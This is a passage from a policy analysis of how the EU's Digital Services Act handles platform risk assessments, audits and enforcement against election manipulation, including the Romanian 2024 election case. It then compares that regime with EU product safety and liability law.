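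Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy reviewed the companies' own 2025 reports on elections and civic discourse. They graded each company on a five-point scale, from very weak to very strong, against four benchmarks drawn from Articles 34 and 35.

| Company | Analysis of its own design | Breadth of civic risks covered | Whether outsiders can check that measures work | Openness about staff and consultation |
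|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search and YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

None of the 20 grades is above "limited", the middle of the scale. The study publishes the questions behind each benchmark but does not explain how the graders turned their answers into a grade, so the differences between companies deserve little weight. The column on checking measures is the most convincing, because readers can confirm for themselves that the companies gave no baseline figures, measurable outcomes or comparison with the measures they had decided against.

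Auditors passed most of the services while reviewers marked the social networks down because the two groups were doing different jobs. An auditor can pass a company that has a documented process for assessing manipulation and follows it, whereas the reviewers wanted to know whether there was less manipulation as a result. Auditors also see unpublished data, so a measure that outsiders cannot verify may still work, but the public record is not enough to tell whether it does.

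Bernard compared the 2025 reports with the previous year's and found surprisingly little new material on generative AI, except from Google. Meta now discussed disinformation largely as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which lets it rely on signals other than the content of posts. Meta also noted that several influence operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. If that is right, one company's success against these operations increases the risk on other companies' platforms, and an assessment of a single service cannot capture this. TikTok described at length what it had done during the Romanian elections of 2024 and 2025, a subject on which the Commission was investigating it.

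### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

Scott and Jahangir searched the latest reports and found that companies now consider generative AI under almost every kind of harm, whereas in 2025 most rated AI as an emerging threat. Google added risks concerning people who discuss suicide with chatbots or form unhealthy attachments to them. AliExpress, an online marketplace, reported that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from genuine ones, much the same problem that social networks have with fake residents.

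X acknowledged that AI features make fake sexual images easier to produce, but it mainly addressed images made elsewhere. Yet its own chatbot, Grok, is under investigation for producing such images. This is the "bad actor" approach again, applied to a tool the company supplies.

TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir say it is unclear whether this figure covers all the synthetic videos on the platform. Without a total, the figure is of little use for judging how well the labelling works. TikTok would have missed about 19 million AI-generated videos if it caught 80% of them, and about 303 million if it caught 20%.

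A video of a cat in a spacesuit also counts the same in this number as a forged speech by a minister. The number does not show how many people saw a video before the label appeared or whether the label changed what they believed. It covers only videos, so it leaves out the AI-written comments and profiles that would make up most of the wind-power campaign.

Independent evidence suggests that false or misleading AI-generated posts often go unlabelled. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers examined posts from October 2025, which falls within TikTok's reporting year. Across six platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated posts they judged false or misleading had a visible label. On TikTok, about a quarter of the posts in the sample were false or misleading, and AI had generated 24% of those, or about 6% of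 the TikTok sample. The sample was limited to contested subjects such as migration, health and the war in Ukraine, so the share across all of TikTok is probably much lower.

The 2026 audits should cover disinformation better. Starting with the 2025–2026 cycle, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation must have their commitments under it audited, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The change does not affect X, which is no longer a signatory.

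### Two reports from the European Board

If companies' reports can't be compared and auditors avoid interpreting the law, someone else has to set a standard. Article 35 gives part of that job to the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. Every year, the Board must work with the Commission to identify the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and set out best practices for reducing them.

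The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025 and adopted its second on 1 July 2026. Neither identifies any best practices. In the second, the Board describes measures that companies reported, without calling any of them "best" or "good", and states that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply with Articles 34 and 35 (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). Unlike the first report, the second groups some of the measures by type of service. The Board intends to identify best practices in later editions.

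The Board has good reasons for caution. If it praised a measure, the Commission might soon afterwards issue a decision on that same measure, and the company would certainly quote the praise in its defence. The evidence in the companies' reports is also too limited to support a ranking of measures. But this means the Board does not tell platforms whether phone checks or limits on new accounts do more to hinder fake networks.

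Readers can also mistake a list without judgements for a list of recommendations. The Polish regulator, UKE, announced the first edition in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) and described its contents as a set of effective measures, although the Board had not assessed their effectiveness.

Watolla's criticism of the first edition is more detailed. The Board did not link each claim to its source, so readers cannot tell whether a company, a researcher or a campaign group reported a risk. It grouped the risks under Article 34's four categories but did not work out which were most common or how they differed between countries, though the law asks for the most prominent and recurrent ones. It also left out the crisis protocols that LinkedIn, TikTok and X describe in their assessments, although it drew attention to disinformation during crises.

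Watolla's objection that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, and ignored foreseeable ones, is less persuasive. The sentence Watolla quotes, that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", seems to mean that the Board was listing possible risks and not confirmed harm. That leaves a different gap, because a list of possible risks cannot show which ones are growing.

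### The case for the reports

The assessments and audits did make useful information public. Before 2024, nobody outside the companies could read a yearly account of how Facebook or TikTok rated its own risks. The audits also disclosed internal rules that the companies had no obvious reason to publish. Facebook's audit report, for example, shows that the company defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, and that it begins to restrict repeat offenders after seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel finds that surprisingly lenient, a criticism that was possible only because the audit disclosed the rule.

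Regulators also use these assessments. The Commission cited TikTok's assessments for 2023 and 2024 when it opened its investigation into the Romanian election. If a company plays down a risk in its assessment, the regulator can use that against it later.

Some secrecy is also justified. If a platform published the exact number of shared devices that makes it suspect a network, the wind-power contractor would stay just below that number. Critics who want to verify a countermeasure are sometimes asking for information that would help the people who run such networks. This is a good reason to withhold detection thresholds, but a weaker reason to withhold totals and error rates. Bernard notes that X has redacted its moderation figures extensively for two years in a row.

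A single report cannot show whether things are improving, but a series can if companies keep measuring the same things. So far they have not. Several companies were still revising their categories and methods in 2025, and Google and YouTube replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" throughout their reports. The disappearance of the word "disinformation" is not evidence that the problem, or YouTube's handling of it, has changed.

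Auditors can provide some continuity even when companies do not. In 2026, the independent auditor FTI found for the second year in a row that Pornhub had failed to protect minors, and rejected the company's argument against checking the age of all its visitors. The company's reasons for the failure are public. No comparable record exists yet for fake accounts.

### Better tests

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls for consistent and reliable metrics. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy want companies to publish figures on how far their recommenders amplify political content and how often moderators make mistakes, and to explain why they chose one countermeasure over another. They also want the Commission to define a core set of indicators. Common definitions would matter more than the number of indicators,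 since figures for "accounts removed" can't be compared unless every company counts accounts in the same way.

Holznagel proposes that auditors stop skipping duties that are under investigation and state what they think the law requires. They should also use the service themselves, with test accounts, and try to get around its safeguards. To test how a platform handles notices, they could submit a large number and record the response, as evaluators did under Germany's earlier law on social networks. The Irish election test did this with 177 items. An auditor with a proper budget could report thousands, repeat the test every year and find out from the company's records why moderators rejected any of them.

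Auditing samples of content would be another big improvement, and Science Feedback has shown how to do it. Its team collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on five contested subjects, using roughly 100 search terms in each of four languages. For each platform and country, it then drew 500 posts at random, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers judged each post, and the team used their judgments to estimate how much of what people see is false.

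The team had used the same method earlier in 2025. Since then, the share of false or misleading posts had risen from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. Science Feedback also found that an account on X that repeatedly posts falsehoods now gets around ten times as much engagement per post as a credible account with a similar following, up from four times. This does not prove that X's recommender favours falsehood, since people may react more to outrageous claims. X's own report lacks this kind of figure.

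The method's weakest point is access to data. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube let the team collect data through their official interfaces, and for the other three it had to rely on search functions and outside tools. An auditor would not have this problem, because Article 37 entitles it to the company's data.

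For influence operations, the sample would have to consist of accounts rather than posts, because a fact-checker can establish that the ministry memo is a forgery but cannot rate a complaint that turbines spoil the view as true or false. The auditor could draw accounts at random, weighted by how often the recommender shows their posts to non-followers, and have investigators check each account's login and device records. That would estimate how much of the recommended material comes from fake accounts, including those the platform's detector has missed.

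The sample would need to be large, because fake accounts are probably rare. If investigators found five among 500, the true share could be between about 0.3% and 2.3%, a range too wide to show whether things had improved since the previous year. To measure a share of around 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, they would have to check about 9,500 accounts. That is a lot of work for an outside firm, but a large platform makes far more moderation decisions than that in a day.

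An adversarial test would complement the sample. With the platform's knowledge, the auditor could have a model create a few hundred harmless personas, let them chat about local buses for three months and then have them all recommend the same fictitious village fair. The auditor could record how many accounts passed the sign-up checks, how long they lasted and how many strangers saw their posts. Afterwards, the auditor would have to delete everything and tell the people who had replied. Running the test in a copy of the service would avoid misleading anyone, but simulated users may react differently from real ones, so an auditor would probably need to do both.

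## Has enforcement of the platform risk duties changed what platforms do?

Auditors can only recommend changes, but the Commission can order them and fine companies that break the rules. Since 2023 it has taken seven final decisions against very large platforms, and some companies have changed features as a result. None of the decisions concerned the manipulation of public debate. The most prominent case on that subject, about the 2024 Romanian presidential election, has been open for almost two years without preliminary findings.

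### From a question to a fine

The Commission usually begins a case by asking a company for documents and explanations. If the answers leave doubts, it can open formal proceedings. It later sets out the suspected breaches in preliminary findings, and the company can read the evidence and reply. Many companies settle at this stage by offering binding commitments. Otherwise the Commission can fine the company and require a plan to fix the breaches, with further penalties if it fails to comply. A ban is unlikely. Peers writes that it essentially requires the company to refuse to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

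The proceedings have no deadline. The table uses dates from the European Commission's public list of its enforcement steps, plus the commitments it accepted from Meta on 30 November 2026.

| Company and subject | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Months from opening to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | 3 |
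| AliExpress: checks on traders, reporting tools, transparency | March 2024 | None | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| Temu: illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
| TikTok: public archive of adverts | February 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| X: paid verification, advert archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
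| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta: reporting and appeals | April 2024 | October 2025 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 |

The median is 22 months. In the fastest case, the Commission threatened interim measures, which are emergency orders made before a case is decided. On 22 April 2024 it announced that it intended to suspend the reward scheme in TikTok Lite, a version of the app that it suspected TikTok had launched without the prior assessment that Article 34 requires. TikTok suspended the scheme itself two days later. The same threat could stop a risky new feature during an election campaign, but it would not help against the 400 fake residents, who use the same sign-up form and feed as everyone else.

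Three of the seven decisions concern marketplaces, one concerns a feature that might be addictive, and the rest deal mainly with transparency and users' rights. The fine on X is the most relevant to influence operations. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X sold its blue "verified" tick without meaningfully checking buyers' identities, so the tick gave a misleading impression of authenticity. The wind-power contractor could have bought a tick for each resident. But the Commission relied on the DSA's ban on deceptive design, not on the duty to assess risks to civic discourse.

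The remedies are specific enough for outsiders to check. TikTok must show each advert in its archive as users saw it and update the archive within 24 hours. Meta has four months to make its reporting and appeal tools easier to use, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission accepted X's compliance plan seven months after fining the company, and Temu's five months after its fine.

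The cases still under way mostly concern health, children and fraud. TikTok received three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design, the protection of minors and the "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the first set "categorically false and entirely meritless". On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which had billions of views in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

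Two of these cases could still help against influence operations. The Meta case tests how much a company must do about outsiders who exploit its platform, as both scammers and covert political operators do. The rabbit-hole case tests the recommender. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a large platform's engagement-based recommendation system. They said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. The Commission could use the same argument against a company that lists coordinated fake accounts as a risk but never examines how its recommender rewards them.

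The Commission has made no decision on manipulation, probably in large part because a breach is hard to prove. Anyone can see that a buyer's name is missing from an advert archive. But to show that a platform mishandled an election, the Commission has to establish what a diligent platform would have done, and it has few benchmarks for this.

### The Romanian election

The Romanian campaign ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024. Within a few weeks Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist whom few voters had heard of, rose to first place in the first round, and most of the online effort for him was on TikTok. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou et al., 2025) summarises what journalists and Romanian intelligence agencies found. A coordinated network of accounts produced fake engagement, especially approving comments. This raised the number of views and prompted TikTok to suggest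 searches about him. Influencers promoted an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing that it was a campaign. Coins and gifts, which viewers send to people who stream live, also helped spread political material.

Romanian intelligence described a "highly organized" guerrilla campaign by accounts posting identical messages, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) cites a DFRLab investigation that found organisers also used Telegram to send material to thousands of "volunteers", telling them to personalise it before posting so that filters would not flag it as spam. A generative model could now personalise the material without the volunteers.

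The official response came quickly, but after the vote:

- On 26 November, 21 Romanian civil society organisations publicly criticised TikTok, the Commission and ANCOM, the national regulator, for not acting openly or early enough.
- On 29 November, five days after the first round, the Commission sent TikTok a request for information.
- On 5 December it ordered TikTok to preserve its information on "actual or foreseeable" risks to elections in the EU, as reported in JURIST's *European Commission orders TikTok to retain information following controversial Romanian election* (2024).
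- On 6 December Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round, partly because of intelligence findings, since declassified, that Russian operations had manipulated social media in Georgescu's favour.
- On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings.

The court applied Romanian electoral law, not the DSA. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend the ruling, and Romania held a new election in May 2025 in which he could not stand, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

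The Commission is investigating whether TikTok managed the risk that coordinated accounts would exploit its recommender, and how it handled political adverts and paid political posts. It is also checking whether TikTok adequately considered regional and linguistic conditions. The initial evidence included TikTok's risk assessments and internal documents, the declassified intelligence and third-party reports, according to The Diplomat Bucharest (2024).

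In January 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that the Commission was still "collecting facts and data from all parties involved" in its investigation of TikTok over Romania's cancelled 2024 elections. They called the pace "unacceptably slow" (Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)). On 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it was still asking TikTok for large amounts of evidence and that more could come from other European elections (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)). Two years without findings is not unusual for a TikTok case, since the Commission took about 24 months to issue findings on addictive design and almost 33 on rabbit holes,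 both in proceedings opened in February 2024.

TikTok made changes before any decision in its case. It improved how it detects and labels political accounts and announced a team of 120 experts for the new election. In March 2025 ANCOM brought platforms, authorities and civil society groups together for a stress test so that the companies could check their readiness. An open case with a possible fine may therefore change a company's behaviour even if it never reaches a decision. But TikTok might have done much of this anyway after the embarrassment of the annulment. The Commission has praised its cooperation, but has not published any measurement showing that fake engagement fell.

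### What remains in dispute

The size of the fake network is disputed. TikTok reported that in 2024 it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians. It also described a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that used mass comments in December 2024 to try to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. Yet bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* reports that TikTok told the Romanian authorities and the Commission it had seen no sign of 25,000 accounts working together for Georgescu.

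Both statements can be true. A commercial seller works for whoever pays, so its accounts need not belong to a candidate's campaign, and TikTok may have found the larger network after its denial. Comments posted in December cannot have affected a vote in November.

It is also unclear why TikTok showed Georgescu to so many people. In an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, the For You feed strongly favoured him over his rival, Elena Lasconi. Fake comments could have caused this, but so could users who watched his videos to the end because they were interested. TikTok's internal data might distinguish between these explanations, which is presumably one reason the Commission keeps asking for more of it.

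Nobody has established how many votes the operation changed. As Albert points out, it is also impossible to know whether stronger measures would have altered the result. The DSA does not require the Commission to prove either. A platform can break Article 35 by neglecting a foreseeable risk to an election, even if the operation that exploited it failed.

### Guidelines and the disinformation code

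While its cases proceed, the Commission also gives platforms general guidance. Its 2024 election guidelines advise very large platforms to label AI-generated material, set up a dedicated team before each vote with staff who know the country and its language, and review afterwards what worked. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them should be able to show that its own measures work as well. They therefore give the Commission part of the benchmark it needs to judge a case like Romania's.

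On 10 November 2026 the Commission published draft revised election guidelines and asked for comments by 23 November (European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). The draft adds measures to deter information manipulation, make recommender systems safer, respond to newer AI and protect candidates. The deadline gives a small organisation in Romania or Ireland only thirteen days to comment on rules drawn partly from its own experience.

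The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began as voluntary promises by platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and researchers. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed it in February 2025, and it has been part of the DSA framework since 1 July 2025. This change brought in yearly audits and made the code a benchmark for compliance with Article 35. The first reports under the new status, published in 2026, cover the second half of 2025 and include those from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, the Commission announced them without assessing whether the measures were sufficient.

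The code also includes the Rapid Response System, a priority channel for reporting disinformation. Platforms acted on only 13 of 85 reports made through it about disinformation in the Irish presidential election.

Companies can choose which of the code's commitments to accept. EFCSN, the European network of fact-checking organisations, complains in *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* (2025) that many platforms have dropped commitments or carried them out only partly, and that most do not use independent fact-checkers, although the election guidelines name their use as an effective measure. Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in that complaint, since platforms pay some of them. But companies do gain more by signing up to less or, like X, leaving the code altogether as audits become stricter. Article 35 still binds every very large platform, so the Commission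 could treat a withdrawal as a reason to ask what the company does instead.

### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives outsiders another way to check on platforms. Researchers can ask for access to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, and X's fine was partly for obstructing this. Vetted researchers can also apply for internal data. Goanta and colleagues set out the procedure:

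1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, stating the research question, the systemic risk and the planned work.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base takes over the application. For most of the large platforms this is Ireland.
3. That regulator sends the platform a reasoned request and specifies how it should give access.
4. The platform agrees or proposes changes, and the two sides may go to mediation.

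The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, eleven months after the Romanian vote. Until then, journalists studying the campaign had to collect TikTok data from outside the platform or rely on commercial tools. The intelligence agencies did not clearly explain how they had investigated TikTok. Outsiders therefore could not verify some of the claims that contributed to the election's annulment.

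Under this procedure, researchers must specify the data they want, but only the company knows what data it holds. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff. Someone investigating the fake residents would want to know whether the accounts share phones, but wouldn't know whether the network records phone identifiers, for how long or under what name. Their request could easily be refused as too vague. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, but not the data itself. The Irish regulator may also become a bottleneck because it will receive so many applications.

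### The charge of censorship

Critics object that a duty to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" is so vague that officials can use it to pressure platforms over lawful speech. The fullest version of this objection is *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), from the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee. The report draws on thousands of internal documents that the committee obtained from technology companies by subpoena.

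The committee's staff argue that the voluntary codes were not voluntary in practice. They quote Google employees who wrote that the company didn't "really have a choice" about taking part, and count more than 90 meetings under the disinformation code between late 2022 and 2024. They also cite a TikTok document that describes 2024 changes to the company's worldwide rules as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "misinformation that undermines public trust" and media taken out of context. Because most platforms apply one set of rules everywhere, the staff conclude that European pressure limits what Americans can post.

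Their best-known example is an August 2024 letter from Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, to X's owner, Elon Musk. Before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton warned that the Commission would "make full use" of its powers if American content had harmful effects in the EU. The Commission played down the letter as Breton's own initiative.

The US government makes much the same complaint. Vice President JD Vance attacked the Romanian annulment in a speech in Munich in February 2025. In December 2025, the State Department barred Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor.

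The Google emails are good evidence that the company felt under pressure, because the employees were writing to colleagues, not campaigning. The possibility of a fine of 6% of turnover can also lead companies to change their rules without an order. But the committee's staff chose which documents to publish, and some read differently in context. A handbook that lists "populist rhetoric" and "political satire", for instance, is about borderline content linked to violent extremism. Some of the pressure also dates from the pandemic, before the DSA existed.

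The fines also don't fit the staff's accusation well. X was fined over its blue ticks, its advert archive and its treatment of researchers, but the staff call the fine the culmination of a ten-year campaign to suppress disfavoured views. None of the three DSA fines was for leaving lawful speech online.

Defenders of the law often answer a different objection, about takedown. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the DSA to American rules on child abuse material and copyright, and AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, stresses that the law specifies removal only for content that is already illegal. Both points are correct about takedown, but they do not settle the dispute over Articles 34 and 35, which deliberately cover lawful material.

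Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk in its own right, so a platform that deletes too much is also failing to manage risk. Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate and to pay particular attention to their effect on fundamental rights. The European Board for Digital Services, in the 2025 report that Pingen summarises, describes systemic risks in terms of platform design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than individual posts. On that reading, an official could ask why a recommender system boosts thousands of newly bought accounts, but could not use Article 35 to demand that a platform remove a satirical video.

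These safeguards constrain the Commission most when it takes a formal decision, because the company can then challenge it in court, as Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations (so far without success). They constrain remarks in private meetings much less. The Commission has taken no final decision on civic discourse, so no court has reviewed one.

More openness from the Commission would help. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, called on the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into the platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). A reasoned decision on Romania would show voters there what TikTok did wrong, if anything, and whether the Commission objected to fake engagement and undisclosed payments or to what Georgescu's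 supporters were saying.

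## How does product safety law control risk before sale, and would it fit manipulation?

The Commission has few benchmarks for judging how a platform handled an election, but EU law provides many for toys. It sets out what manufacturers must check before sale and what inspectors must do if a toy still proves dangerous. The AI Act adopts this structure for high-risk systems, so the record with ordinary products gives some idea of what duties before release can achieve.

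### A toy train on its way to the shops

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out what a toy manufacturer has to do, for example one that makes a wooden train for two-year-olds with carriages held together by small magnets. The regulation entered into force in January 2026, and most of it will apply from August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Until then, manufacturers can follow the 2009 directive it replaces, which has much the same structure.

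The manufacturer starts with a safety assessment. It lists the chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, fire, hygiene and radioactivity hazards, and assesses how far a child might be exposed to each. The train has to be safe when children use it as intended "or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A two-year-old could foreseeably chew a carriage until the magnet comes loose, and strong magnets can perforate a child's intestine, so the manufacturer has to design the carriage so that the magnet stays in. It cannot print "not for children under three" on the box instead, because the regulation forbids such warnings where they conflict with the toy's intended or foreseeable use.

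The law mostly sets out the results a toy must achieve, known as essential requirements. The general requirement is that the toy must not endanger anyone, and particular requirements cover specific hazards, for example by limiting toxic metals. European standardisation organisations then write harmonised standards, which turn these requirements into technical specifications and tests. Following a standard is voluntary, but once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a toy built to it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

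The next step is the conformity assessment. If harmonised standards cover every relevant hazard and the manufacturer has followed them, it can do the whole assessment itself, and the train can go on sale without any outside check. If there is no suitable standard, or the manufacturer has followed it only in part, an independent testing organisation known as a notified body must examine the design and review its certificate at least every five years. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the train and keeps the paperwork for ten years. The marking is the manufacturer's own declaration, though many buyers probably take it for an official seal of approval.

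After that, national market surveillance authorities take over. If they find that the train breaks the rules, they can tell the manufacturer to fix it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from buyers, and they can ban it themselves if the manufacturer does too little. They also alert the other member states. If no other authority objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries have to restrict the train too. A manufacturer that discovers a danger on its own must immediately inform the authorities and the public.

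### Correction after sale

Product safety law relies heavily on this second stage. The Commission's evaluation of the 2009 directive found it generally effective, but also found many unsafe toys still on the market. Toys were the second most frequent subject of alerts in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products in 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Toy safety* page. Alerts count what inspectors find, so a high number may partly reflect frequent checks. Some toys that met every particular requirement when they went on sale still turned out to endanger children, so the new regulation lets authorities act against a compliant toy.

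Even for toys, with decades of standards and hazards that a laboratory can measure, prior assessment reduces the number of dangerous products that inspectors have to track down but does not replace removal. Removal could be much easier for AI, except with open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user overnight, which no toy manufacturer can do with trains already in people's homes.

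Product law also defines what must be taken down, a definition that takedown lacks for influence operations. Under the toy regulation, an online offer of a toy that breaks the rules counts as illegal content under the DSA, so a marketplace that receives a valid notice has to act on it. In its cases against Temu and AliExpress, the Commission could likewise point to products that broke existing laws.

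### Products without their own rules

Candles, furniture and many other consumer goods have no law as detailed as the one for toys. Since December 2024, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, has covered them and filled gaps in the specialised laws. Companies may sell only safe products. Manufacturers have to analyse the risks, keep the technical file for ten years, investigate complaints and take corrective action. In a recall, they have to contact buyers directly where they can.

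A "product" is any item that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. The definition does not mention software, so lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot qualifies on its own. The larger obstacle is that "safe" refers to the health and safety of consumers. A chatbot that writes complaints about wind turbines for 400 fictitious residents does not injure the contractor who uses it or the voters who read the complaints, so an authority would find it hard to order a recall on these grounds.

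The idea of safety is widening a little. The new toy regulation expects manufacturers of internet-connected toys to consider risks to mental health where appropriate. But this is still harm to a particular child that a doctor could diagnose, unlike harm to public debate.

### Paying for the damage

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) lets people sue when a product harms them. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

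The biggest change in the revised Product Liability Directive concerns software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone programs, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. The maker of a commercial chatbot will therefore be liable for defects in much the same way as the maker of a household appliance.

Article 6 limits the kinds of damage that count:

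- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

The directive does not cover harm to an election or to public debate, and only natural persons can claim. A government that had to rerun a referendum could not recover the cost. A candidate whose AI-generated double announced her withdrawal, as happened in Ireland, could not claim for lost votes or a damaged reputation. She might have a claim if the episode gave her a diagnosed psychological illness, but she would also have to show that the software was defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so the forged ministry memo cannot be defective, though the software that produced it can be.

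Leaving elections out was probably sensible, because courts would otherwise have to decide how many votes a false story had changed and what each vote was worth.

### When prior rules work better than lawsuits

The American legal scholar Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, examined when society should regulate a risky activity in advance and when it should leave the matter to lawsuits afterwards. The answer depends on four factors:

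1. Knowledge. If companies understand their risks better than officials do, liability has an advantage, because a company that expects to pay for harm will choose suitable precautions itself.
2. Ability to pay. If the harm could exceed everything the wrongdoer owns, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak and regulation is better.
3. The chance of escaping a lawsuit. If victims cannot trace the harm or have too little reason to sue, regulation is again better.
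4. Administrative cost. This usually favours liability, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred. As Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out, a regulator ordinarily has to check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the second and third factors into a formula. Let x be a company's spending on precautions, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. The best outcome for society is the x that minimises

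x + p(x) × h

A company with assets y that has a probability q of facing a lawsuit will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose the forged memo could force a rerun of the referendum, at a cost of €10 million, and that spending x thousand euros on precautions cuts the probability to 1 / (1 + x). The best level of spending is then €99,000, which leaves a 1% chance of a rerun. If the platform sees only a 1% chance that anyone will sue it successfully, it behaves as if the harm were €100,000, so it spends €9,000 and the chance of a rerun is 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a platform worth billions can underinvest because a successful lawsuit is unlikely.

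A rule that required every platform to spend €99,000 would fix this only if all platforms posed the same risk. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average risk but not each company's, so a uniform standard is too strict for some and too lax for others. The best policy is often to set a somewhat lower standard for everybody and use liability to push the riskiest companies further. But if the threat of a lawsuit is weak enough, liability adds nothing. In the example, a platform that would spend only €9,000 to avoid lawsuits will do no more than a stricter rule requires.

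The table applies the four factors to a covert influence operation.

| Factor | Operator | Platform | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it know more than the regulator? | Yes, it planned the campaign | Yes, it holds the login, device and recommendation data | Partly. It can test the model and see its own customers' requests, but not where the output goes |
| Could it pay? | A state could, a small contractor probably not | Yes, if it is very large | The biggest could, a small developer might not |
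| Would it escape a lawsuit? | Almost always, if it is hidden or abroad | Usually, because few voters can show a loss of their own | Usually, because few people can trace a post to a model |
| Is regulation affordable? | No, inspectors would have to find it first | Yes, the Commission has designated only 28 services | Yes for the most capable models, which few companies make |

For the operator, the second and third factors favour regulation, but regulation fails too. Shavell's model is about accidents, which people would rather avoid if precautions were cheap enough. The contractor is paid to cause the harm and would not apply for a licence to run fake residents. Criminal penalties may deter people within reach of a European court, but they do little to deter an office in another country whose government approves of the work.

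The law therefore turns to gatekeepers, the legal economists' term for companies whose services the operator needs. Regulating a gatekeeper helps only if the operator cannot easily go around it. An operator can replace one text generator with another in an afternoon, but cannot easily replace a social network that half the country's voters use. This is a reason to expect more from duties on platforms than from duties on AI providers, at least for campaigns that depend on social media.

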